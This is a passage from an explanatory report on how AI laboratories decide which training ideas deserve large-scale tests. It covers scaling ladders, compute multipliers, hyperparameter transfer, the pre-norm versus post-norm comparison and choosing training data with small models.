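The curves cross at 11,000 chip-hours. A laboratory that compared scores after 1,000 chip-hours would pick the wrong recipe for a long run, although it might catch the mistake in time by fitting a curve to the scores. Real design choices follow the same pattern. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer answers or using larger batches raises the performance ceiling but slows early progress.

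The researchers tested their forecasts on two long runs with their best recipe. One used 100,000 chip-hours on a model of 8 billion parameters, and the other used 50,000 on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. Both runs' scores closely followed the curves fitted to their earlier parts, which is good evidence that a laboratory can forecast how a long run will continue. The larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and then surpassed it. Because the study compares only two model sizes at this length, it is weaker evidence that the same recipe would be best for a much larger model.

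### Habits from small datasets

Some training habits date from when researchers trained networks repeatedly on a small, fixed dataset. The main danger was that a network would memorise its examples and do badly on new ones. Researchers therefore relied on regularisation, meaning techniques such as weight decay that discourage memorising. They also favoured learning rates close to the highest stable value, which tended to give better results on new examples. Language models typically train on so much text that the greater danger is learning too little from it. Xiao argued in 2024 that habits suited to small, repeated datasets could be harmful when training these models.

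Two of Xiao's examples described earlier, the package of three changes and the fixed learning rate, did well only in smaller models. Developers of large models have since adopted some of the remedies. Microsoft's trillion-parameter model and DeepSeek-V4 both use a form of QK-Norm, the technique that removed the instability in Xiao's wide networks. DeepSeek says QK-Norm stops the numbers inside attention from exploding, which makes a separate fix unnecessary. Xiao also found that AdamW scales better if weight decay falls in inverse proportion to width, and Qiu and colleagues extended that rule to Muon and SOAP.

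Weight decay remained useful at scale, but for a different reason. Wen and colleagues point out that in many layers of a modern transformer, multiplying a parameter matrix by a constant barely changes the network's output, because a normalisation step cancels the constant. Penalising large parameters in those layers therefore cannot do much to prevent memorising. But an update of a given size changes a large matrix's direction less than a small one's, so weight decay keeps the network learning at a useful speed by limiting the matrix's size.

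Overfitting may also be becoming a danger again as laboratories run short of good text and repeat what they have. Xin describes how Microsoft accounts for this in its tests for MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A small test model needs less text than a large one. If both drew on the same collection, the small model would repeat fewer documents and need less regularisation, so its best settings would be a poor guide to those for the large model. Microsoft therefore gives each test model a proportionally smaller collection, so that models of every size repeat each source equally often.

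### Missing failures

Laboratories rarely publish methods that failed at scale. Microsoft AI writes that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets "often diminish as the compute budget increases", which suggests that the company has seen many such cases, but few have been publicly identified. A failed large run is expensive and brings no product to promote, and publishing it may save competitors from the same mistake. When developers do describe a failure, they have often found a remedy, as Nvidia had with SOAP. MiniMax's account of why it gave up linear attention is a rare exception.

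Selective publication makes methods that look good in small tests seem more reliable than they are. Suppose 20 methods look good in small tests and half of them keep their advantage at scale. If laboratories publish eight of the ten successes and one of the ten failures, a reader will see eight successes in nine cases and conclude that almost 90% of promising methods scale well, when the true share is 50%.

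Small studies have a similar bias. Wen and colleagues list ten published optimisers, nine of them with claimed speed-ups of at least 2x, but none of the ten alternatives they tested themselves exceeded about 1.4x. The remaining claim, 1.4x for SOAP, came from researchers who had tuned AdamW separately, and it was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Some biases work in the other direction. The record also leaves out ideas that researchers dropped after a small test, and academic groups can rarely afford careful comparisons far above a billion parameters. They can report that a gain is shrinking at that size, as Wen and colleagues did, but only a large laboratory can test what happens to the gain in larger models, and it may not publish the result.

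### How strong the evidence is

The table describes how each method's advantage over the alternative changes with scale.

| Method | Direction of change with scale | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Muon instead of AdamW | Falls to 1.1 or stays near 1.4 up to about 1.4 billion parameters, depending on settings; still ahead in larger runs | Good that an advantage remains; weak on its size in large models |
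| Muon with Hyperball | Keeps a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3 at 1.2 billion parameters; still ahead at 8 billion | Moderate up to 1.2 billion; weak above |
| Reduced weight decay late in Muon training | Small gain that grows | Weak: three tiny models |
| SOAP with outdated gradients | Unstable but recovers at 621 million parameters; fails at 8 billion | Moderate: one laboratory, which identified the cause |
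| Mixture of experts instead of dense models | Gain rises with sparsity and probably with compute | Strong for sparsity; moderate for compute |
| Reinforcement learning instead of distillation | Loses in small models; more useful in large ones, which may have no teacher | Moderate: the small models' recipes were not the best available |
| Longer answers and larger batches in reinforcement learning | Slower at first, better in long runs | Moderate: one large study |
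| One fixed learning rate for all widths | Works in narrow networks, increasingly harmful in wide ones | Strong: several groups |
| Xiao's package of three changes | Helps below about 2–3 × 10^20 FLOP, hurts above | Weak: one study, and a different learning rate might remove the harm |

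## How do researchers decide which ideas deserve a large test?

A laboratory with hundreds of ideas doesn't have enough compute to try each one in a large model, so it has to choose based on evidence that takes less compute to gather, or adopt some ideas untested. Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, describes a month he spent revisiting decisions he had "yolo'ed", or made without testing, while working on OpenAI's deep research agent. Skipping tests gets a model built quickly, but afterwards nobody knows which decisions helped, so Wei had to test them one at a time.

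Large laboratories mostly filter ideas in stages. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, described this process on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025. Ideally, a researcher codes an idea in a day and tries it in small training runs that take an hour or two. Most ideas give unpromising results and go no further. Researchers scale up each remaining idea on its own, then combine the ones that still look good in a single model and test them together at large scale. Gemini's leaders gave a similar account in 2026, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. Researchers share a pool of compute, so many people run small experiments and present the results, and the group combines the promising ideas.

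### Climbing the ladder

Reflection AI, a company that builds open models, gives much more detail in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. Before training it, the company tested every proposed change on a scaling ladder of models that use about 300 million to 6 billion parameters per token. Every model on the ladder has the same ratios of training text to parameters and of width to depth, so that the models differ as little as possible except in scale.

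With a fixed ratio of text to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. If the final run used the same ratio, the 6-billion-parameter run took about a fifteenth of the final run's compute, and a 500-million-parameter run about 1/2,200. Reflection found little signal below 500 million parameters. Runs smaller than that can still catch bugs, but they are little help in judging whether an idea is good.

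Reflection first trains its existing recipe at every rung and fits a curve to the results:

L = aC^b + c

L is the loss on text held back from training, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants, with b negative. Researchers use this curve to estimate how much compute the existing recipe would need to match a new idea's loss, and from that they calculate the idea's compute multiplier. When Qiu and colleagues compared optimisers, they avoided choosing a formula by drawing straight lines between the old method's measured results on logarithmic axes. But when a new method beat all of those results, they had to extend the last line beyond the data.

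Reflection treats a multiplier within 5% of 1 as noise. This standard is demanding because, by the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 5% gain lowers the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model only from 2.530 to about 2.524. The threshold also misses small gains that add up, since ten real improvements of 3% each would be worth 34% if they multiplied. The company accepts a change if it reliably raises the multiplier across the rungs without making training unstable or lowering scores on other tests. The same rule applies to changes in training data and arithmetic precision.

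A ladder takes less compute than its number of runs suggests, because most of the compute goes to the few runs on the top rungs. Lourie and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget among the rungs to get the most accurate forecast. In their example, the small models get many runs but little compute, and most of the budget goes to a few runs near the target size.

### Comparing methods at equal compute

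A fair comparison of two methods gives both the same compute and trains each at its own best model size, since the best sizes may differ. By the Chinchilla formula, a model twice the ideal size, trained on half the text, does only as well as an ideally sized model trained with 16% less compute. That loss would hide the gain from an idea with a compute multiplier of 1.2.

To compare two methods, researchers run an IsoFLOP sweep for each, fixing the compute and varying the model size. With 10^20 FLOP per run, for example, they could train a 500-million-parameter model on 33 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model on 17 billion, and a 2-billion-parameter model on 8 billion. Plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve for each method, and researchers compare the lowest points of the two curves.

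*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public procedure of this kind for new architectures. The procedure uses five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and has three levels of thoroughness. The table shows what each level requires, assuming five model sizes per budget in the sweeps and a grid of four learning rates by four batch sizes.

| What the researchers tune for the new design | Training runs | Compute |
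|---|---|---|
| Nothing: they reuse the old design's best settings | 5 | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Model size and amount of text | 25 | 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size | 400 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |

The level that takes the least compute favours the old design because it uses settings that researchers chose for that design. Wang and colleagues recommend it when the two designs are similar enough to share their best settings. So a more unusual idea takes more compute to test fairly, even in small models.

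Ideas that pass are then tested in a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 150 billion tokens and then on 10 billion tokens of longer texts. The main run takes about nine times the compute of the largest single run in the first phase. Researchers use it to check whether the gain persists with longer training and to test directly for skills that smaller models lack. They compare only finished runs, because the ranking can reverse as the learning rate falls.

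### Carrying settings up the ladder

The 400 runs in the table show why laboratories cannot retune everything at every model size. Instead, laboratories tune small models thoroughly and use a rule to convert the settings for larger ones, which is called hyperparameter transfer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed the best-known rule, maximal update parametrization (muP). It keeps the effect of each training update the same size in networks of every width.

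Consider a layer in which each output is a sum of n inputs, each multiplied by a parameter. Before training, the parameters are random, so many terms cancel and the sum grows only with the square root of n. If the parameters start with a size of about 1/√n and the inputs have a size of about 1, the outputs have a size of about 1 at any width.

Training moves each parameter in the direction that pushes the output towards a better prediction, so the n small changes add up instead of cancelling. AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so one update can change an output by about n times the learning rate.

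With a learning rate of 0.001, an update changes the output by about 0.26 in a network of width 256 but by 4.1 in a network of width 4,096, which is far larger than an output of about 1. MuP divides the learning rate by the width, so the wider network uses a rate 16 times lower and an update again changes the output by 0.26. A rate that suits the narrow network should therefore also suit the wide one after this conversion. Some layers are treated differently, such as the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, which keeps the same learning rate because it involves no sum over the width. The method is called "maximal" because every layer learns as fast as it can without its outputs growing with width. Even lower rates would also be stable, but parts of a very wide network would hardly learn.

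This explains why Metz found that wider networks needed lower learning rates. Keeping signals at a stable size matters for more than choosing settings. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), Beren Millidge calls it the most critical property of an architecture that scales.

MuP accounts for a model's width, but large runs also have more layers, more text and larger batches. Reflection instead uses a fitted formula, in which the best learning rate falls with model size and the amount of training text, and rises with batch size. Doubling the text lowers the rate by 20%, and quadrupling the batch size doubles the rate. The company took the exponents for text and batch size from earlier research and fitted the effect of model size to many runs on the lower rungs. *Selected Experiment Reports*, from Marin, an open project to build language models, concludes that muP was "not worth it compared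 to our heuristic version". Qiu and colleagues, who used muP to set the learning rate, found signs that it might break down in still larger models. A rule that suits the standard method may also fail for a new one, as the AdamW rule did for Muon. A good idea may then seem to lose its advantage as models grow.

### Forecasting the result at full scale

OpenAI made the best-known forecast from small runs for GPT-4, which it released in 2023. According to Wei, GPT-4's loss could be predicted from the loss curve of smaller models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of its compute. If loss scales with the exponent reported in the Chinchilla paper, reducible loss falls about fivefold over that range. Some test results could also be predicted from models trained with about a thousandth of the compute, but Wei notes that other abilities were unpredictable even from models trained with half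 of GPT-4's compute.

A laboratory can use a forecast of this kind to predict what its current recipe will achieve and to notice mistakes. If a larger model does worse than the curve predicts, something is probably wrong with its settings or code. Metz had heard that OpenAI often thinks about scaling this way. Reflection reports that Beam matched its forecast, which was made from a ladder of training runs spanning four orders of magnitude of compute.

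Choosing between ideas requires forecasting the multiplier, which is harder. Suppose a lab measures the multipliers of three ideas at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and plans a final run at 10,000. It assumes that each multiplier keeps changing by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Idea | 1 unit | 10 units | 100 units | Forecast for 10,000 units | Forecast if measurements are 5% off |
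|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.98 |
| Steady | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.03 to 1.39 |
| Rising | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 1.18 to 1.59 |

The fading idea looks best at the smallest scale but would harm the final model. The last column shows how far the forecast moves if the first and third measurements are off by 5% in opposite directions. The laboratory can safely drop the fading idea, but it cannot be sure that the rising idea will beat the steady one.

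Measurements of real ideas are often just as hard to interpret. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.13 to 1.29 for a new variant of mixture of experts, with no trend across four scales. That is good evidence of a gain, but the multiplier could still be slowly rising or falling with scale. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted separate scaling laws to three architectures and found no clear difference between their exponents. It also fitted a version with shared exponents, which makes the other estimates less noisy but largely assumes that no architecture gains on another with scale.

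### Testing changes together

An idea that helps on its own may not help alongside other new ideas. Shazeer said that combining promising improvements fails "50% of the time". Dean's example was a change in how a model takes in video, which might interact with a change in how training updates its parameters. The problem was milder in the MIT experiments on older transformer components, where the gains shrank when the components were combined.

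Reflection deals with this by periodically bundling many proposed changes and training the next-largest model on the ladder with them. If the result matches the projection, the bundle becomes the new baseline for later tests. This lets researchers find interactions between changes early, and gives the teams responsible for later stages of training a model to try their methods on. But if the result falls short, researchers have to take the bundle apart to find the cause, as they would after a failed gamble.

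*No Second Run* (2026), by the Chinese research groups SII and Xinxu AI, doubts that small runs can settle such questions. It argues that when architecture, data, training recipe and software all affect one another, a study that separates their effects takes as many resources as the run it was meant to protect. The groups instead used two pilot runs of their 30-billion-parameter model to find and fix problems, stopping them after 1 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. They then trained the main model on 11.8 trillion tokens. After 1 trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run.

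The pilots clearly helped, and they used only about a third as many tokens as the main run. But the groups changed the data and the recipe together, so we can't tell from the scores how much any one idea contributed. Pilots are a good way to make the next model work, but they are a poor substitute for a ladder when a laboratory wants to know which ideas to keep for the model after that.

A measured gain is only part of the case for including an idea in the final run. Shazeer pointed out that every addition makes the system more complicated, slower and riskier, while every researcher wants their own invention included. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team gathers evidence for deciding what to include. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* reports how the team's leader, Ted Moskovitz, described the work at a London conference in June 2026. The team asks whether an experiment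 is worth its cost and whether the answer would help make Claude smarter, even if another question is more interesting. It gives its findings to the people who plan the big training runs, to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute. Moskovitz stressed that controlled experiments are hard because so many things change at once, and that researchers need to know what an experiment does not show.

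### When to exempt an idea from the small test

None of these laboratories has published a rule for when an idea can skip the small test, and Reflection requires every change to its initial training recipe to go through the ladder. But the reasons small experiments mislead suggest when an exception makes sense.

The clearest case for a large test is an idea whose mechanism should make it more useful at larger scale, such as one that reduces the time chips spend waiting for each other. Millidge gives a more general example, which follows from Sutton's bitter lesson. Built-in assumptions about the data help small models, which cannot learn the data's full structure themselves, but hold back large ones. An idea that removes such an assumption may therefore do badly in a small model even if it would help a large one.

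An inventor can make up a reason why almost any failed idea would work at large scale. The reason is more convincing if it predicts something the laboratory can easily measure. For example, if the idea is supposed to reduce waiting, researchers can look up how long the chips waited in the last large run. If the wait was short, the idea can't save much time.

A multiplier that rises along the ladder is stronger evidence because it comes from the idea's own results. In the earlier example of crossing curves, the new method's multiplier was rising steadily, but a rule that accepts only ideas with gains at every rung would reject the method. Testing at one more rung would show whether the curves cross.

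The remaining case is an idea that needs an ability small models lack. Wei's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Small models write confused reasoning and do worse than if they had answered directly, while large ones do much better. A laboratory can find this out by trying the prompt on a large model it already has. Many ideas for reinforcement learning also start from a trained model. Skipping the small test for these ideas can take fairly little compute, whereas testing a new architecture or optimiser usually requires training a new model from scratch.

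Researchers make some discoveries by accident, without anyone having proposed the idea for a test. Shazeer said that bugs in training code usually do nothing or make a model worse, but occasionally make it better. Researchers then learn from a change they would never have chosen to test at that scale.

### What screening saves and what it loses

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which three help at every scale, two help only in large models, and 95 are useless. A small test passes 80% of the ideas that help at every scale and 10% of each of the other two groups. A large test is always right but takes as much compute as 100 small ones. This ratio is realistic, since the 6-billion rung of Beam's ladder takes about 144 times the compute of a 500-million rung.

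If the laboratory gives every idea a small test, 12.1 pass on average: 2.4 that help at every scale, 0.2 that help only in large models, and 9.5 that are useless. Testing those 12.1 at large scale brings the total compute to the equivalent of 1,310 small tests, and the laboratory finds 2.6 useful ideas. Testing all 100 ideas at large scale would take as much compute as 10,000 small tests and find all five useful ones. Screening uses the compute of about 500 small tests for each useful idea found, compared with 2,000 without it, but it misses 1.8 of the two ideas that help only in large models. Finding the useful ideas that screening missed would take the compute of about 3,600 small tests each.

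Suppose researchers add a medium-scale test that uses as much compute as ten small tests. Suppose also that 90% of the ideas that help at every scale pass it, as do 70% of those that need a large model and 10% of the useless ones. The effect of adding this test depends on which ideas reach it.

| Plan | Cost for 100 ideas, in small tests | Useful ideas found | Of these, ideas that need scale |
|---|---|---|---|
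| Small test, then large | 1,310 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Large test for everything | 10,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Small test, then middle, then large | 546 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Middle test for everything, then large | 2,360 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Small test with exemptions, then middle, then large | 831 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Adding a medium-scale test after the small one cuts the compute needed by more than half, because it removes most of the useless ideas before the large test. It cannot recover useful ideas that the small test has already rejected. Sending every idea straight to the medium-scale test finds most of those but uses more than four times as much compute.

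The last plan lets researchers send some ideas that fail the small test to the middle rung anyway. The table is based on the assumption that they do this for 75% of the failed ideas that need scale and 10% of the other failures. The laboratory then finds more useful ideas than with the original screening, including over five times as many that need scale, at less than two-thirds of the cost.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, took a middle step like this. Its 2.8-trillion-parameter model K3 is a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, an earlier model with 48 billion parameters, as Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Kimi Linear combines linear and full attention. MiniMax gave up that kind of mixture after its larger models reasoned poorly with it. A working 48-billion-parameter model gave Moonshot much better evidence than a small test would have, though K3 has 58 times as many parameters.

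How much a laboratory should screen also depends on how many ideas it has. Suppose it has compute for 10,000 small tests and an unlimited supply of ideas like these. If it gave every idea a large test, it would cover 100 ideas and find five useful ones, including two that need scale. With the original screening, it would cover about 760 ideas and find 20 useful ones, including 1.5 that need scale. Although this screening rejects 90% of scale-dependent ideas, the laboratory would find nearly as many of them because it would cover many more ideas. With exemptions and a middle rung, it would cover about 1,200 ideas and find 40 useful ones, including 13 that need scale. But people or AI systems would have to think of all those ideas and write the code for them. A laboratory with only 100 ideas has to use more compute on each one to find the useful ideas that screening would miss.

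The plan with exemptions also depends on research judgement. If researchers exempted a random 10% of all the failures, the plan would take the equivalent of about 740 small tests per 100 ideas and find 2.5 useful ones, only 0.3 of which need testing at large scale. Recognising which failures deserve another look therefore finds 0.8 more useful ideas per 100, for the equivalent of about 90 more small tests. At the original screening's rate of about 500 small tests per useful idea, finding another 0.8 would take about 400.

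## Can small experiments be made trustworthy?

A laboratory can try to make the small test more accurate instead of exempting ideas from it. Lourie and colleagues propose a way to do this in a paper published in August 2026 and revised in October. They argue that poor tuning, not small size, is mainly why other researchers found scaling laws unreliable in very small models and concluded that training sizeable ones was unavoidable. A tiny model's loss depends heavily on its hyperparameters, so a few badly chosen settings can hide a pattern that is regular among the best-tuned models.

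### How poor tuning hides a scaling law

The researchers trained ordinary transformers of seven sizes, from 4 million to 268 million parameters, on educational web pages. Each model read 32 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. For each run they drew seven settings at random from wide ranges, including batch size, weight decay and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 each at 67 million and 134 million parameters, and 64 at 268 million.

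They then fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to the best losses of the models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They used the next two sizes to refine the method and kept the 268-million-parameter models for the final test. The formula's typical error on those models was about 0.0045 bits per character, although training them took 64 times as much compute as training the largest models in the fit.

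Thorough tuning mattered more than any other part of the procedure. The researchers compared searches of 4, 16, 64 and 256 random configurations at each size. The best losses from small searches were too erratic to show the law, but it became visible as the searches grew.

Small models need wide searches because few of their settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. We can use these figures to calculate how likely a random search is to find at least one good setting.

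| Configurations tried | Chance of a good setting at 4 million parameters | Chance at 134 million |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 256 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The smaller model needs about four times as many tries for the same chance of finding a good setting. If a researcher compares two methods at 4 million parameters and tries four settings for each, the chance of finding a good setting for both is only about 8%.

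To compare methods whose losses differ by 1%, the search has to get close to the optimum, not just find one good setting. How quickly it gets there depends on how many settings, or combinations of settings, noticeably affect the loss near the optimum. Lourie and colleagues estimate that this number falls from two in small models to one in larger ones. By their formula, if two matter, 100 tries near the optimum bring the gap between the expected loss and the best loss down to about 1% of the range of losses in that region. Reaching the same point takes about 14 tries if one matters and almost 900 if three do. The formula ignores random differences between runs.

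Sensitivity falls substantially only when model size and the amount of training text increase together. A small model trained on a lot of text is still hard to tune, as is a larger model trained on little text.

Larger models may tolerate more settings, but a setting chosen on a small model can be wrong for a large one, as Metz found with learning rates. Lourie and colleagues tried several formulas for predicting how any combination of settings would perform at 268 million parameters. The best formula allowed the best settings to change with scale, but its typical error was about 0.08 bits per character, far larger than the error in predicting the best loss. They therefore tuned each size separately instead of relying on hyperparameter transfer.

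Poor tuning can also mislead researchers at larger sizes, as the disagreement over Muon's advantage showed.

### What a careful small experiment costs

A wide search is practical with small models because training compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion. A billion-parameter model is about 8 times as large as one with 134 million parameters and takes about 64 times the compute. It is about 256 times as large as one with 4 million parameters and takes about 65,000 times the compute.

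Lourie and colleagues used this arithmetic to plan their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm transformers, which differ in where they put the normalisation steps.

| Parameters | Runs equal in cost to one billion-parameter run | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs | Combined cost, in billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 65,536 | 128 | 511 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 128 | 512 | 0.63 |
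| 134 million | 64 | 128 | 128 | 4.00 |

The 639 smallest runs together use 1% as much compute as a single billion-parameter run. All the runs together use 4.6 times as much as that single run, mostly at the largest size. The researchers also extended every run from eight intermediate points to see how it would end with a lower learning rate, which roughly doubles the compute. The whole comparison takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A frontier laboratory could run many such comparisons, but each one requires more than 1,500 runs to answer a single question.

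### Pre-norm or post-norm?

The normalisation question was a good test because larger experiments had given mixed results. Researchers introduced pre-norm in 2018 to make training more stable. An influential 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for machine translation with plenty of training data. Researchers settled on pre-norm only after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

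Lourie and colleagues first checked whether they had tuned both designs well enough, and found post-norm harder to tune at every stage. Near an optimum, the results of a random search should follow a known statistical pattern. The pre-norm results fit this pattern readily, but the post-norm results fit it only among the very best runs. As the models grew, pre-norm results also clustered more tightly around the best loss, while many post-norm runs remained stuck at a worse one.

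The researchers then checked that loss was a fair measure of ability. On several multiple-choice tests, pre-norm and post-norm models with the same loss had about the same accuracy, so a design that reached a given loss with less compute was better. Finally, they fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and tested them at 134 million parameters, where the pre-norm law predicted the result very well and the post-norm law reasonably well.

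Pre-norm did better throughout the tested range, but the forecast that gives each design its own loss floor, E, predicts that post-norm will eventually do better. The test at 134 million parameters did not show whether the floors differ, because forecasts with shared and separate floors predicted the result about equally well.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a laboratory measures both designs at compute x = 1 and x = 16, and fits these formulas:

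Pre-norm: 1.00 + 0.50 · x^−0.1

Post-norm, same floor: 1.00 + 0.55 · x^−0.0973

Post-norm, separate floor: 0.80 + 0.75 · x^−0.0687

| Compute (x) | Pre-norm | Post-norm, same floor | Post-norm, separate floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.550 | 1.550 |
| 16 | 1.379 | 1.420 | 1.420 |
| 256 | 1.287 | 1.321 | 1.312 |
| 10,000 | 1.199 | 1.224 | 1.198 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.126 | 1.143 | 1.090 |

The two post-norm formulas fit the measurements equally well and still nearly agree at x = 256. But at x = 1,000,000, one predicts that post-norm is behind and the other that it is clearly ahead. As compute grows, the reducible loss shrinks, so the comparison depends more on the loss floors, which are the hardest part to estimate from small models.

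Lourie and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting the law to several independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes. The fitted curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied widely.

Long forecasts would be sensitive to small measurement errors even if researchers knew the floor. Suppose the reducible loss measured at 34 million parameters is 1% too high. A fit through the four smallest sizes would then overstate the reducible loss by 1.6% at 268 million parameters and by almost 5% at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to a formula in the paper. With Chinchilla's exponent, a 5% error in reducible loss is equivalent to an error of about 30% in compute, which is larger than the gain from many real improvements.

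Lourie and colleagues still chose pre-norm, arguing that a theoretically better design is worse in practice if nobody can find good settings for it.

### Post-norm in larger models

Larger experiments support their verdict on the original post-norm, but not on every design derived from it. *SpanNorm* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain post-norm failed to train at 5 billion parameters. The paper's own design, which normalises in the post-norm style but adds a shortcut across each block of the network, trained successfully. Its average test scores were 1 to 2.5 points higher than pre-norm's in four models, ranging from 740 million parameters to a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts.

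Chen and Wei (2026) explain in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* why plain post-norm fails in deep networks. Each layer adds its result to its input and then normalises the sum. In their simplified analysis, this shrinks the gradient passing back through the layer by a factor of about 1.4. Over 64 layers, that compounds to a factor of about four billion, so the early layers barely learn. Their design, KEEL, multiplies the input by the number of layers before the addition and normalises the data entering each layer's calculation. By the same analysis, about 99% of the gradient remains after 64 layers.

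KEEL beat pre-norm at every depth tested. Its average lead across 14 benchmarks was 1.7 points with 64 layers, 1.2 with 128, 3.8 with 512 and 3.0 with 1,024. In models with up to 3 billion parameters, KEEL had a higher loss than pre-norm early in training but a lower one by the end of a run on 10 billion tokens. Its lead was larger after 40 billion tokens.

Chen and Wei tuned this comparison lightly by the standards of Lourie and colleagues, trying three or four learning rates where they tuned at all. They trained both the KEEL and pre-norm models with 64 layers at a learning rate of 0.009, although pre-norm had become unstable above about 0.0077 in a separate stress test. The shared rate may therefore have favoured KEEL.

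Some developers now combine the two older designs. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the open models OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both before and after each main calculation.

The small experiments therefore correctly identified the better of two existing designs, but the best design may be one they did not include. More accurate tests help a laboratory choose among its ideas, but researchers still have to come up with new designs like KEEL.

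### Choosing training data with small models

Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model or training procedure, and exclude changes in the training data. Models trained on the same data had similar abilities when they had the same loss. If the data change, two models can have the same loss but be good at different things. A laboratory must then compare test scores directly, but small models' scores are noisy.

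The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit, built *DataDecide* to measure how well experiments on small models predict which training data is best for larger ones. Its researchers trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points. The datasets differed in their sources, their filters and how thoroughly their makers had removed duplicates. The researchers then checked how often comparing small models correctly identified the better of two datasets, meaning the one that gave billion-parameter models the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

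Experiments with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so the predictions would be wrong for about 60 of them.

Prediction accuracy also depended on the test. Experiments with small models could predict which data would give the best scores on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, using about 100,000 times less compute than the final runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were better than chance only when they came from partly trained billion-parameter models.

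A finer measure of success made small experiments more predictive on some tests. Small models almost never write correct programs, so their scores on two coding tests did not help identify the better dataset. But the probability they assigned to correct programs predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time. Using probabilities did not help on two mathematics tests.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, criticise *DataDecide* for training on every dataset with the same settings, because the best learning rate depends on the data. They compared a widely used dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. When they trained models of 125 million parameters on each, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed which dataset did better.

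One recommendation is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. A model trained this way learns little, but its results show whether the data push its parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on other text. Larger steps add effects that vary with the learning rate and can change how the datasets rank. In a test of 23 datasets, the small models' rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those of larger, well-tuned models at ordinary learning rates, and above 0.92 at low ones. This supports the view that tuning causes many failures of small tests, though the larger models had at most 1 billion parameters and never saw the same text twice.

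### When the best data change with scale

Repeated text creates a different problem, which no learning rate can fix. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small, high-quality collection with ordinary web pages to find the best proportions. If a collection of 100 million tokens makes up 20% of a training run of 10 billion tokens, the model reads it 20 times. In a test a sixteenth as long, the same mixture repeats it only 1.25 times, so a larger share of good text looks harmless in the test.

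Zhou and colleagues addressed this by shrinking the collection of good text in proportion to the test, much as Microsoft does for its test models. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and Wikipedia as the good text, an ordinary short test misjudged the best share of web pages by 85 percentage points. With the smaller collection, the error was 10 points. The ordinary method could match that accuracy by following the trend across several longer tests, but two tests used 19% of the full run's tokens and four used 94%.

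The test used the same model as the full run and only shortened its training, so it does not show that a small model can choose data for a large one. Models of different sizes needed similar amounts of repetition in short runs but different amounts in long ones. With a 30-million-parameter model, shrinking the collection made the forecast from a single test less accurate.

Model size also affects how strictly a laboratory should filter its data. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. In models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after enough training. In a 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filtered versions still gave lower loss than the unfiltered sample, and the gap showed no sign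 of closing.

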